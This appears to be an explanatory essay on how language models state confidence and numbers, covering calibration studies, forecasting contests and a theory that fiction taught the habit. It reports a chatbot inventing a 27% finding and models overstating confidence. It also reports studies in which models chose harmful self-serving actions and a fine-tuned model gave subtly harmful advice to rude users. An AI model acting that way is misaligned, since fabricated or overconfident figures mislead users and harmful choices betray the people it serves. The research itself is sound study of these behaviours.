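In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in April 2026 to summarize a research paper he had written with a colleague. Claude responded that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. That figure appears nowhere in the paper, and he and his colleague did not study memory. They ran poetry workshops about environmental change with two community groups, one for people with mental health needs and one for asylum seekers and refugees, and analyzed the poems.

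This is the closest a chatbot comes to C-3PO's habit of giving an exact number without data to support it. A rounded figure of "about 30%" would have been just as baseless. Illingworth notes that a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem fact-checked, and that he caught the mistake only because the paper was his.

One anecdote can't show how often this happens. Illingworth thinks models have improved a lot since April, at least in his own use, and he now mostly runs into summaries that overstate their sources. He cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts and found that most of the models generalized more broadly than the texts. For 100 medical articles, the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as expert ones to contain broad generalizations. Newer models did worse on the whole, although the Claude models stayed close to the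 originals. He also cites a 2026 study of six models that measured how far their summaries overstated causes.

Chatbots also give real figures that are out of date. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and some of the answers presented outdated information as current. These errors are similar to the invented 27%, but an outdated figure has a source that a reader can find. The frequency of outdated figures doesn't tell us how often a model invents one.

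### Ninety, ninety-five, a hundred

Stated confidence is much easier to study, because researchers can ask thousands of questions with known answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, did this with six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of Meta's Llama 4 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used three sets of questions:

- 1,000 four-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects
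- 1,319 math word problems from GSM8K
- 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions

After each answer, the models were prompted for a whole number from 0 to 100, "where 0 means no confidence at all and 100 means absolute certainty". The table shows averages over the three sets. Its last column is the extra Brier penalty per answer for stating the most common number instead of the true success rate.

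| Model | Commonest number | Share of answers | Share for the top three numbers | Right when it gave the commonest | Brier cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 79% | 0.044 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 79% | 0.012 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 76% | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 83% | 0.014 |
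| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 71% | 0.084 |

The three most common numbers make up 78% to 92% of each model's answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers available. Qwen3-30B, the least varied, used 15. Gemini's confidence had about 0.95 bits of variety, slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin flip. Using every number equally often would give 6.66 bits.

Miscalibration adds the squared gap between the stated number and the true rate to the expected Brier penalty, so GPT-5.2's extra ten points added 0.10² = 0.01 per answer. Its expected penalty on those answers was 0.1375, and would have been 0.1275 if it had given 85. Under the log rule, the extra ten points added about 0.1 bits per answer, which is about 100 million times what a perfectly calibrated Spock would lose by rounding 7,824.7 to 7,800. Gemini's habit of giving 100 is worse, because under the log rule its first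 wrong answer at 100 makes the total penalty infinite.

How much to correct GPT-5.2's stated confidence depends on the questions. When the model gave 95%, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA. A user who read every 95% as 85% would therefore underestimate its accuracy on MMLU and overestimate it on TruthfulQA.

Gemini was also only slightly more accurate when it gave 100 than when it gave a lower number. On MMLU, it gave 100 for 66% of the questions and got 83% of those right. It got 82% of all the questions right, so it must have got about 80% of the rest right.

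Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from marking errors. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the GSM8K problems right by the paper's count, which is surprisingly low for a strong model on school math. If automatic marking rejected some correct answers, those answers would look like confident mistakes. This happened in a trivia test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), where checking the apparent errors by hand raised one model's accuracy by four points and the other's by three. Errors on that scale would explain much of GPT-5.2's gap on MMLU, but not Gemini's overall gap of 21 points.

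Spock and C-3PO give more digits than they can support. Language models' usual fault is giving a round number without support, like the 25% from the ship's computer Maggy. Few readers will question such a number, because a figure like 95% sounds like what a sensible person would say when nearly sure.

The main experiment could not test for spurious decimals because its prompt asked for whole numbers. Decimals were still uncommon in a pilot without that instruction, where about 8% of the replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

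People also favor round numbers. About 74% of the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's tournament were multiples of five, compared with 89% to 97% for these six models. The comparison is rough because the people were forecasting world events, while the models were rating their own answers to test questions.

### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also tested whether the models would adapt to unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, 95% confidence is about 69. Multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of the models' answers on that scale, though they are only a fifth of its whole numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the answers, and between 9% and 21% of the answers were well outside the scale.

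Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made all six models' numbers less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. With 60 meaning no confidence and 100 meaning certainty, 50% confidence should be reported as 80, but the models' numbers clustered near 100.

A scale of 0 to 20 gave the best results. Compared with the usual scale of 0 to 100, it reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 8 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and from 15 to 11 for Gemini. The paper also reports that every model's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, after adjusting for how well the model did the task. Each step on the 0–20 scale equals five points on the usual one, so models that already answer in multiples of five lose almost no precision by switching.

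The claim about separating right answers from wrong ones needs a replication, because the paper's figures are not quite consistent. The paper reports that Gemini's confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. But Gemini gave 100 to so many answers, both right and wrong, that this figure could not have been above about 62%.

### Does the number move with the wording?

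If a model's stated confidence reflected a fixed inner estimate, rephrasing the request shouldn't change it much. Meyer and colleagues tested this on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, with 99 trivia questions. They kept each answer fixed and asked how likely it was to be correct, then asked again in different words. The third time, they asked how likely the answer was to be *wrong* and subtracted the result from 100%.

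Rewording the request changed the confidence the models gave by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a company showed users only the answers with at least 80% confidence and sent the rest to a person for checking, the rewording would have moved 4% to 9% of the answers across that threshold. Some of the change in Sonnet's answers may come from random sampling, which the researchers switched off for DeepSeek but couldn't for Sonnet.

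The timing of the request mattered even more for DeepSeek. When it gave its confidence together with the answer, the numbers were close to its actual accuracy. When asked in a separate request afterwards, it gave an average confidence of 78% for answers that were right 91% of the time. The same model can therefore be well calibrated or clearly underconfident about the same answers, depending on how someone asks.

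The same test contains the best recent evidence that stated confidence is useful. A score called AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence number than a randomly chosen wrong one, again with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The confidence given with the answer scored 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. A user who checked the lowest-confidence answers first would have found most of the mistakes quickly.

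Those scores rest on only nine mistakes by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. Moving one mistake from the bottom of the ranking to the top could lower either score by more than 0.1. In another trial, DeepSeek wrote 100 claims for short biographies and gave its confidence in each. Wikipedia contradicted only five of the claims, and DeepSeek's average confidence in those was 83%, compared with 92% for the claims Wikipedia supported. DeepSeek was right to be less confident in the false claims, but 83% is still far too high for them.

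### Token probabilities and commitment

A model also has a measure of confidence that it doesn't write out, the probability it assigns to the next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability it assigns to the letter it picks, called the token probability. Developers with access to the model's internal numbers can read it directly, but most users can't.

A small model's stated confidence can be far from its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two measures in five open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten choices per question. The models were right only 16% to 29% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities. On easier tests, the difference in calibration between the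 two measures mostly shrank or reversed.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Google's small model Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, but got only 57% of them right. Its stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how evenly the model had spread its probability over possible first words did better, at 0.701.

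Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what stated confidence measures if it measures correctness poorly. The experiment has two stages. In the first, the model answers a question and states its confidence, without being told about the second stage. Later, it sees its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or abstains with "I don't know".

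He ran this on GPT-4o, Qwen 3 and two Gemma models, with two sets of questions that were hard for all four. He asked for confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and on a ten-step scale with verbal labels. He then tested whether each measure was better at predicting if the answer was correct or if the model would commit to it.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Typical advantage when predicting commitment |
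| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Ten labeled steps | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |

Stated confidence predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but predicted much better whether the model would keep it. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

If a model commits whenever its confidence is above some cutoff, confidence will predict commitment well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment, but it was close to useless for predicting correctness. It might be random error that affects both the stated number and the later choice.

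The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Gemma 4, he also altered the model's internal activity along a direction linked to stated confidence, which changed how it made its later choice. So the link between stated confidence and commitment seems to be more than a coincidence in the scores. A "95" from these models is better read as a sign that the model has settled on its answer than as a sign that such answers are right 95% of the time.

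These weak scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.94 and 0.96 on trivia. Claude Sonnet 5 is newer than GPT-4o, and it was right on about 92% of its questions, while Kumaran's four models were right on 29% to 65% of theirs. It may be easier for a model to identify the occasional question it has no information about than to sort through hundreds it has partial information about. The trivia test is also very small. Anyone who wants to rely on stated confidence should test it on their own model and kind of question.

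### Ranges that are too narrow

A model can also express uncertainty with a range. Four recent tests show that models, like people, are overprecise.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The three main models they tested were small and are now old. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. *CausalDS* (2026) had twelve models work as data analysts and collected 2,231 of the ranges they gave for the size of an effect.

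*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 forecasting questions about quantities in the news, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search only articles from before then.

| Task | Chance stated for the range | How often the range held the true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
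| Fermi questions | 99% | about 65% |
| Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and settings |
| Effects estimated from data | 95% | 39% |
| Quantities in the news | 90% | 62% to 79%, depending on the model |

On the Fermi questions, asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level barely changed how often its ranges contained the answer. They contained it 63% of the time when prompted for 90% confidence, 59% when prompted for 95%, and 64% when prompted for 99%. Readers therefore couldn't use the confidence level to judge which ranges were more reliable.

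Bigger models did better on the population statistics, but still not well. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-5.2 and under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving models more time to reason made their ranges wider on average but didn't clearly make them contain the true value more often. The models also tended to guess low on health questions from a US survey, where the median guess was 18% and the median true figure was 40%. Hobor and colleagues chose figures that didn't appear in published sources and had to be calculated from survey data, so their test is harder than looking up a well-known statistic.

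The models did best on the news forecasts, possibly because they could search for recent figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer 79% of the time, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 76% and GPT-5.4 at 75%. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company. Most models reached more than 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but most were below 65% when it was over 100,000. Web search doesn't always help, though. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, it made the estimates worse overall, especially for models that were already accurate.

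A model could reach any coverage it liked by giving enormous ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also graded the ranges with a score that penalizes width. The impossibility result about scoring ranges, from the discussion of error bars, concerned ranges of *probabilities*. A range for a quantity that someone will later measure does have a proper score. For a 90% range, it is:

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

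Suppose the true value is 65. A range of 40 to 60 has a width of 20 and misses by 5, so its penalty is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. A range of 30 to 70 contains the true value, so its penalty is just its width, 40.

With a multiplier of 20, the best range to give is the honest 90% range. Raising the top of the range slightly always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times as much if the true value is higher still. Raising the top is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 20, and the same holds for lowering the bottom. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side. For a 95% range, the multiplier is 40. The researchers applied the formula to logarithms because questions with answers in the millions would otherwise have outweighed the rest.

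When two models' ranges contain the answer about equally often, this score can reverse their order. GPT-5.1's ranges contained the answer slightly less often than GPT-5.4's, but it scored better because its ranges were better placed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gave wide ranges that still missed the answer about a third of the time. All the models gave relatively wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off, so the ranges contain some information about which questions are hard, even though they are too narrow overall.

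### Forecasts of events

AI has done best at forecasting events. Metaculus, the forecasting site that uses the log score, runs a regular contest, FutureEval, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led the latest round by an average of 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie (p = 0.935).

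On a yes-or-no question, the contest's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability for the actual outcome to the other's. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points, so they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A deficit of 0.26 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.3%.

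| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The p-value of the last result implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could still be a few points better than the other. But a lead of 20 points would have shown up clearly, and no lead near that size remains.

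*ForecastBench*, a separate test, also compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. The human results date from 2024, so that comparison depends on adjusting for differences in question difficulty. FutureEval is the cleaner test because both teams forecast the same questions in the same season.

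These forecasts are ranked by a proper scoring rule, on questions whose answers nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

The team's forecast combines ten bots built for forecasting, often with several models and their own news searches, so its record doesn't show how accurate a percentage from a single chatbot is. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer round. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

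## Whether the models' numbers come from fiction

The percentages that a single chatbot gives look little like C-3PO's odds. He says 3,720 to 1, and the chatbot says 95%. Yet both tend to sound surer than their records justify. The theory that fiction taught models this habit needs three things to be true:

- Scenes in which machines quote odds are in the training text.
- The model connects those scenes with its own role as an AI.
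- The connection changes the numbers it gives to users.

The evidence gets weaker down the list.

### From the scenes to the assistant

The models' training data very likely includes these scenes, since screenplays, episode transcripts and fan catalogues are on the open web. Fiction also affects what a model learns. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares BERT, an early language model, with a version trained only on Wikipedia, and finds that BERT learned about characters from fiction.

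Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model acts when a prompt identifies it as an AI. They trained several versions of a fairly small model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter flagged and replaced 9.3% of that text, including any page that named a fictional AI such as HAL 9000 or Skynet and any page that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". Two more versions were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

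The models then answered two sets of questions in which an AI had to choose between a safe action and a harmful one that would further its own goals. The added documents covered the situations in only one of the sets.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% |
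| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Part of the effect survived the later training that turned the models into assistants. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. So adding more text about C-3PO to the training data doesn't necessarily make the assistant more like him.

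The study is good evidence that text about AI can shape an assistant, but weaker evidence that C-3PO has done so. It measured choices between actions, not calibration or the style of the models' numbers. The added documents hardly changed the models' scores on a general personality test, so their effect may be narrow. Tice and colleagues also tried adding long stories about admirable AIs, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than short documents about how an AI behaves in a specific situation. One reason they suggest is that so much of a story is plot and scenery.

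*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers more relevant evidence for the theory, because its stories tie a response to a situation, as odds-quoting scenes do. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the adviser, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who insulted it, and in none with a polite user. Without those 100 stories, the rate for rude users was below 1%. A robot that answers every dangerous plan with the odds against it follows the same kind of pattern, so a model could plausibly learn that too.

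The assistant copied some characters more than others. In one experiment, helpful advisers had one odd habit and dismissive advisers had another. The assistant showed the helpful advisers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive advisers' about 10%. Whether a character was an AI seemed to matter much less. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans.

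An assistant might well copy Spock and C-3PO, because they are polite and well-informed advisers. But if it is as likely to copy human advisers as robots, it would also copy the doctors, engineers and weather forecasters in its training text, who far outnumber the fictional advisers and mostly don't talk like C-3PO.

Scenes that quote odds may also be too rare in real training text to have the same effect. The 100 stories made up 1.7% of the set. The same share of the 500 billion tokens (pieces of text) in Tice and colleagues' main stage of training would be 8.5 billion tokens, or 17 million scenes of 500 tokens each. The web is unlikely to hold that many such scenes, even counting every copy and retelling. However, *Story Imprinting* cites earlier work in which the number of examples needed to plant a behavior stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. In the paper's own dilution tests,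 simple habits survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary chats, but a mixture more like real training text made the effect much weaker in a model without assistant training.

### What each explanation predicts

The theory also has to beat several duller explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Fiction about machines | Decimals and long odds, especially when the model plays a machine |
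| People's own round numbers | Multiples of five and ten, in roughly the proportions people use |
| Frequency of number tokens | The same favorite numbers on any scale, whatever they mean on it |
| Generic talk of confidence | Numbers that depend on the wording of the request more than on the question |
| Later training that rewards sounding sure | More overconfidence after the assistant training than before it |
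| Prompts that demand a number | Numbers whose form and size change with the prompt |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For instance, people's rounding could explain why models favor 90 and 95 percent, while the later training could explain why those numbers are too high.

Fiction is a poor explanation for the form of these numbers. The models' stated confidence clusters on a few round numbers, and decimals were rare even in the pilot by Dai and Wang that allowed them.

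However, these tests were unlikely to detect an influence from fiction. They asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, which can't express odds of 3,720 to 1. They also asked models to rate their own answers to quiz questions, which C-3PO almost never does. He gives odds on whether people will survive. A fairer test would describe a risky plan, ask for the chance of success, and let the model choose how to express it.

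Such a test could also check the direction of the errors. C-3PO is far too pessimistic about the heroes' chances, so a model that copied him would underestimate how likely risky plans are to succeed. The models in most of the quiz studies instead overestimate how likely their own answers are to be right. Both errors count as overconfidence, but it would be odd if copying C-3PO's pessimism led models to overrate their own answers.

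### Numbers before the model writes them

Dai and Wang also looked at the probabilities that two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, gave to different numbers just before writing their confidence. They took the most likely numbers and added up the share of probability on multiples of five.

| Scale | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-235B | If all numbers were equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
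| 0 to 100 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 21% |
| 0 to 20 | 67.3% | 69.8% | 24% |

The models therefore give very little weight to numbers like 87 or 93. This is also slight evidence against a hidden tendency to give K-2SO's percentages, since a reply of "97.6" has to begin with 97, although the prompt had already ruled out decimals.

How the researchers ran the models may explain a little of the clustering. With randomness switched off, a model always gives its most probable answer. If 40% of people in some situation would say 95 and the rest would give various other numbers, the model would give 95 every time. With ordinary randomness, multiples of five still made up 88% of GPT-5.2's answers on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, down from 94%.

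Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often number tokens appear in the training text, but they didn't count those tokens. They report a correlation above 0.9 between the probability the models assigned to round numbers and how often the models gave them. This adds little support for their explanation, because a model that always writes its most probable token would show such a correlation whatever caused the clustering.

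Raw frequency can't be the whole explanation either. Numbers like 1, 2 and 10 are much more common in ordinary writing than 95, yet the models give 90, 95 and 100 most often. The explanation must depend on which numbers tend to follow words like "confidence" or "sure". People wrote most of that text, so this explanation merges with the one based on people's own use of round numbers. The odd scales don't clearly distinguish the two explanations, because a person who was nearly certain might also say 70 on a scale from 0 to 73.

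### Tracing confidence back to the training text

A more direct approach is to look for the training documents that influenced a particular number. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, did this with a method they call TracVC. They mainly used the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training text. For each of about 4,800 questions, the method works as follows:

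1. The model answers the question and then gives the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer is correct.
2. A search engine finds the ten training documents that share the most words with the question and answer.
3. It also finds the ten that share the most words with the request for a probability and the number given.
4. For each document, the researchers calculate how training on it would change the model, and compare that with the change that would make the model's actual reply more likely. The closer the two changes are in direction, the higher the document's influence score.
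5. They compare each document about the question with each document about confidence, which makes 100 comparisons per question.

The final ratio is the number of comparisons in which documents about the question had more influence on the stated confidence, divided by the number in which documents about confidence had more. A ratio above 1 means that documents about the question usually had more influence.

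| Model | Ratio | Comparisons won by text about the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

For OLMo2-13B, the largest of the three models, documents that merely talked about confidence were more often the stronger influence than documents about the subject. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. In one of their examples, a document from the confidence group strongly influenced OLMo-7B's number for a question about the genre of *Foxy Brown*.

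This gives only modest support to the explanation based on generic talk of confidence. The percentages are close to 50%, and the results for the two smaller models point the other way. The result for OLMo2-13B also depends on how the scores are combined. The documents about the question had higher average influence, but scored lower in most of the individual comparisons.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The search matches words instead of meanings, it finds only ten documents of each kind, and a document in one group may also contain the other kind of information. Individual influence scores are noisy, so the researchers report totals over many questions.

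The search is the biggest problem for the question of fiction. TracVC would probably miss C-3PO's line about "successfully navigating an asteroid field", even if the scene had a large influence, because the line shares almost no words with the request, "Provide the probability that your answer is correct". If the search did find it, the scene would go into the confidence group alongside statistics lessons and survey forms. The study never separates fiction from the rest, so a ratio of 0.78 is not evidence for or against C-3PO's influence.

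A follow-up could use the same models but replace the search with a collection of a few thousand scenes that quote odds, an equal number of weather forecasts and medical risk figures, and some scenes without numbers. It would then compare their influence on the same answers. This would take much less compute than training new models.

### Playing a role

If models have learned that machines talk in exact odds, playing a machine should make them give exact odds more often. Roles can change stated confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B answer science questions in sets of ten, sometimes in the role of an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laypeople, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

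To measure confidence, the researchers described a third person, "A", as an expert or a layperson and asked the model how many questions A would get right. It is sensible to expect a higher score from an expert, so the result is less strange than it sounds. The mismatch arises because a model's knowledge of physics doesn't change when it is told to play a physicist or a layperson.

A second experiment is more relevant to the theory because its prompts were about the model itself. Each prompt gave the model a race, a gender and an age, then asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude became underconfident in every human role, by amounts that followed stereotypes, while GPT-4o's confidence stayed close to its accuracy. An ordinary person would get fewer of these questions right than the model does, so a lower estimate suits the role. The result could also fit the fiction theory,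 if confidence falls when the model stops playing a machine, but the theory isn't needed to explain it.

In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models personalities instead. The models judged how relevant documents were to web searches and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A highly neurotic personality reduced the models' overconfidence but also lowered their confidence when they were right. A careless personality gave the best overall balance between overconfidence and underconfidence. The personalities also changed the relevance judgments. For DeepSeek-V3, a disagreeable personality raised a standard measure of agreement with human judges from 0.275 to 0.308.

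On those results, a model that played an anxious character like C-3PO should be less overconfident. However, none of the eleven conditions used a machine character, and neither did Xu and colleagues. The forecaster role that Dai and Wang gave GPT-5.2 barely changed how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. These studies show that roles can change stated confidence, but they don't test the prediction about machines.

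Older work doesn't test it either. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto studied phrases expressing certainty and uncertainty in 2023. Battle and Gollapudi reported in 2024 that a prompt in the style of *Star Trek* helped one model with school math, but that result concerned accuracy rather than stated odds. The models are also long out of date.

### The later training and the prompt

Two of the more ordinary explanations have stronger support. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares models from five families before and after the training that makes them assistants, using the same 22,267 factual questions. Each model made 38 to 104 confident errors before this training and 10 to 35 times as many after it. Qwen3-8B, for instance, went from about 50 to 1,768, or 8% of all the questions. In one model from Mistral, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.7 to 26.4 percentage points.

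The models had been trained on science fiction before the assistant training, and their confidence was still well calibrated at that point. This counts against fiction as the sole cause of overconfidence, but it doesn't rule fiction out. The later training teaches the model to play an AI assistant, and on the fiction theory, that role leads it to answer like C-3PO. Also, the study measured the models' internal probabilities, which can differ a lot from the percentages they write.

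*The Magic Correlations* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy established in the first stage of training persists through later fine-tuning. The two results can both be right, because a correlation doesn't measure the overall level of confidence. If the later training raised every confidence by ten points, the correlation would stay the same, but the calibration would be much worse. The first stage may largely determine which subjects a model is more confident about, while the assistant training raises its confidence across all of them.

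The prompt can matter just as much. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 difficult factual questions. When the model gave an answer and its confidence together, its average confidence was 87% and it got 31% right. When they asked only how many questions in each set it could answer, and collected the answers separately, its confidence was 25% and it got 36% right. The second prompt didn't mention robots or ask for caution. Changing the request alone lowered the stated confidence by 62 points, a bigger effect than anyone has shown for fiction.

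### Copying the form or sharing the function

One part of the theory is the causal claim that models copy the form of the fictional scenes, meaning the decimals, the long odds and the timing just before something dangerous. The evidence so far is mostly against this claim, at least for confidence in quiz answers.

The other claim is that a model's percentage can give the same impression as C-3PO's odds, which suggest that somebody has done a calculation, although the audience never sees the data or his record. A chatbot's "95% sure" can do this if nobody has checked how often its 95% answers are right. So can an invented statistic, like the 27% memory boost that Claude attributed to a paper on poetry. This can be true even if the models didn't learn the habit from fiction. People used impressive numbers to win arguments long before there were robots, and screenwriters gave C-3PO his odds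 because audiences already took exact figures as a sign of expertise. Chatbots could have learned to use such figures from advertisements, or from human graders who preferred confident answers.

Removing the scenes from the training text might make models' percentages more reliable if the models copied the form from them, but it would not help if the percentages only share the function of the fictional odds.

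### An experiment that could settle it

The studies of how stories and portrayals of AI shape assistants already contain most of the method. Researchers could write several thousand short scenes in which someone proposes a dangerous plan and an adviser comments on its chances. As in the best-controlled experiments in *Story Imprinting*, they would write each scene once with blanks and fill in the blanks differently for each version. The versions would differ in two ways:

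- The adviser is a robot or a human navigator.
- The forecast is exact ("3,720 to 1"), round ("about 4,000 to 1") or verbal ("very unlikely").

Each of the six sets of scenes would go to a separate copy of the same model near the end of its first stage of training, and a seventh copy would get the scenes without any forecast. Adding the text late keeps the cost down and may strengthen the effect. When Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AIs only in the last 1% of that stage, the model chose the harmful action 73.5% of the time, compared with 51% when they spread about ten times as many documents over the whole stage. All seven copies would then go through the same assistant training.

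The researchers would test each copy as an ordinary assistant, as a robot in a story and as a human expert. They should ask quiz questions and questions about real future events and risky plans, without saying what form the answer should take. For each reply, they would record whether it contained a number and how many digits the number had. Where the outcomes became known, they would also measure how well calibrated the numbers were.

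The number of digits in a model's percentages and the calibration of those percentages need separate measurements, because a model could copy one of C-3PO's habits without the other. Learning to say 94.7% instead of 95% would have almost no effect on its score. A model could also learn to greatly underestimate the chance that risky plans will succeed, as he does, while still using round numbers.

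If scenes with exact robots added more digits to the model's numbers than scenes with exact humans, especially when the model played a robot, that would be the first direct support for the fiction theory. If both kinds of scene had the same effect, that would mean the model learns how to state numbers from any adviser, as the preliminary result on AI characters suggests. If the extra digits appeared only when the model played a robot, it would have learned how robots talk in stories, which is harmless and what a novelist would want.

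Adding scenes can show only that such text is *able* to change a model's numbers. To find out whether the scenes already on the web have done so, someone would have to remove them and train a model from scratch. That would take a lot of computing, since each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The effect would probably also be small. Suppose 8% of a model's free-form replies contain a decimal. At two standard errors, detecting a rise to 10% after adding scenes would take about 1,600 replies from each model, and detecting a fall to 7% after removing them would take about 5,500. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

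A rough version of the removal test is possible now. Tice and colleagues have released their models, including the one trained on data with most of the text about AI filtered out, so anyone can ask the filtered and unfiltered models for percentages and compare them. The comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed machine learning papers and probably left in many pages about Spock, since he isn't a machine.

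## How a machine can state odds well

People who read a language model's percentages have to decide how far to trust them. They judge partly by the digits, so even a machine with accurate odds can mislead them by how it writes those odds down.

### What listeners infer from exact numbers

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer ran two experiments, published in 2014, on how people respond to precise numbers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013), 187 undergraduates in the first experiment read ten questions with numerical answers and judged how confident each answerer had been. Answers like "2,611 miles" sounded more confident to them than answers like "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 people guessed prices in a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, with suggestions from an audience, and chose whom to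 consult in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60.

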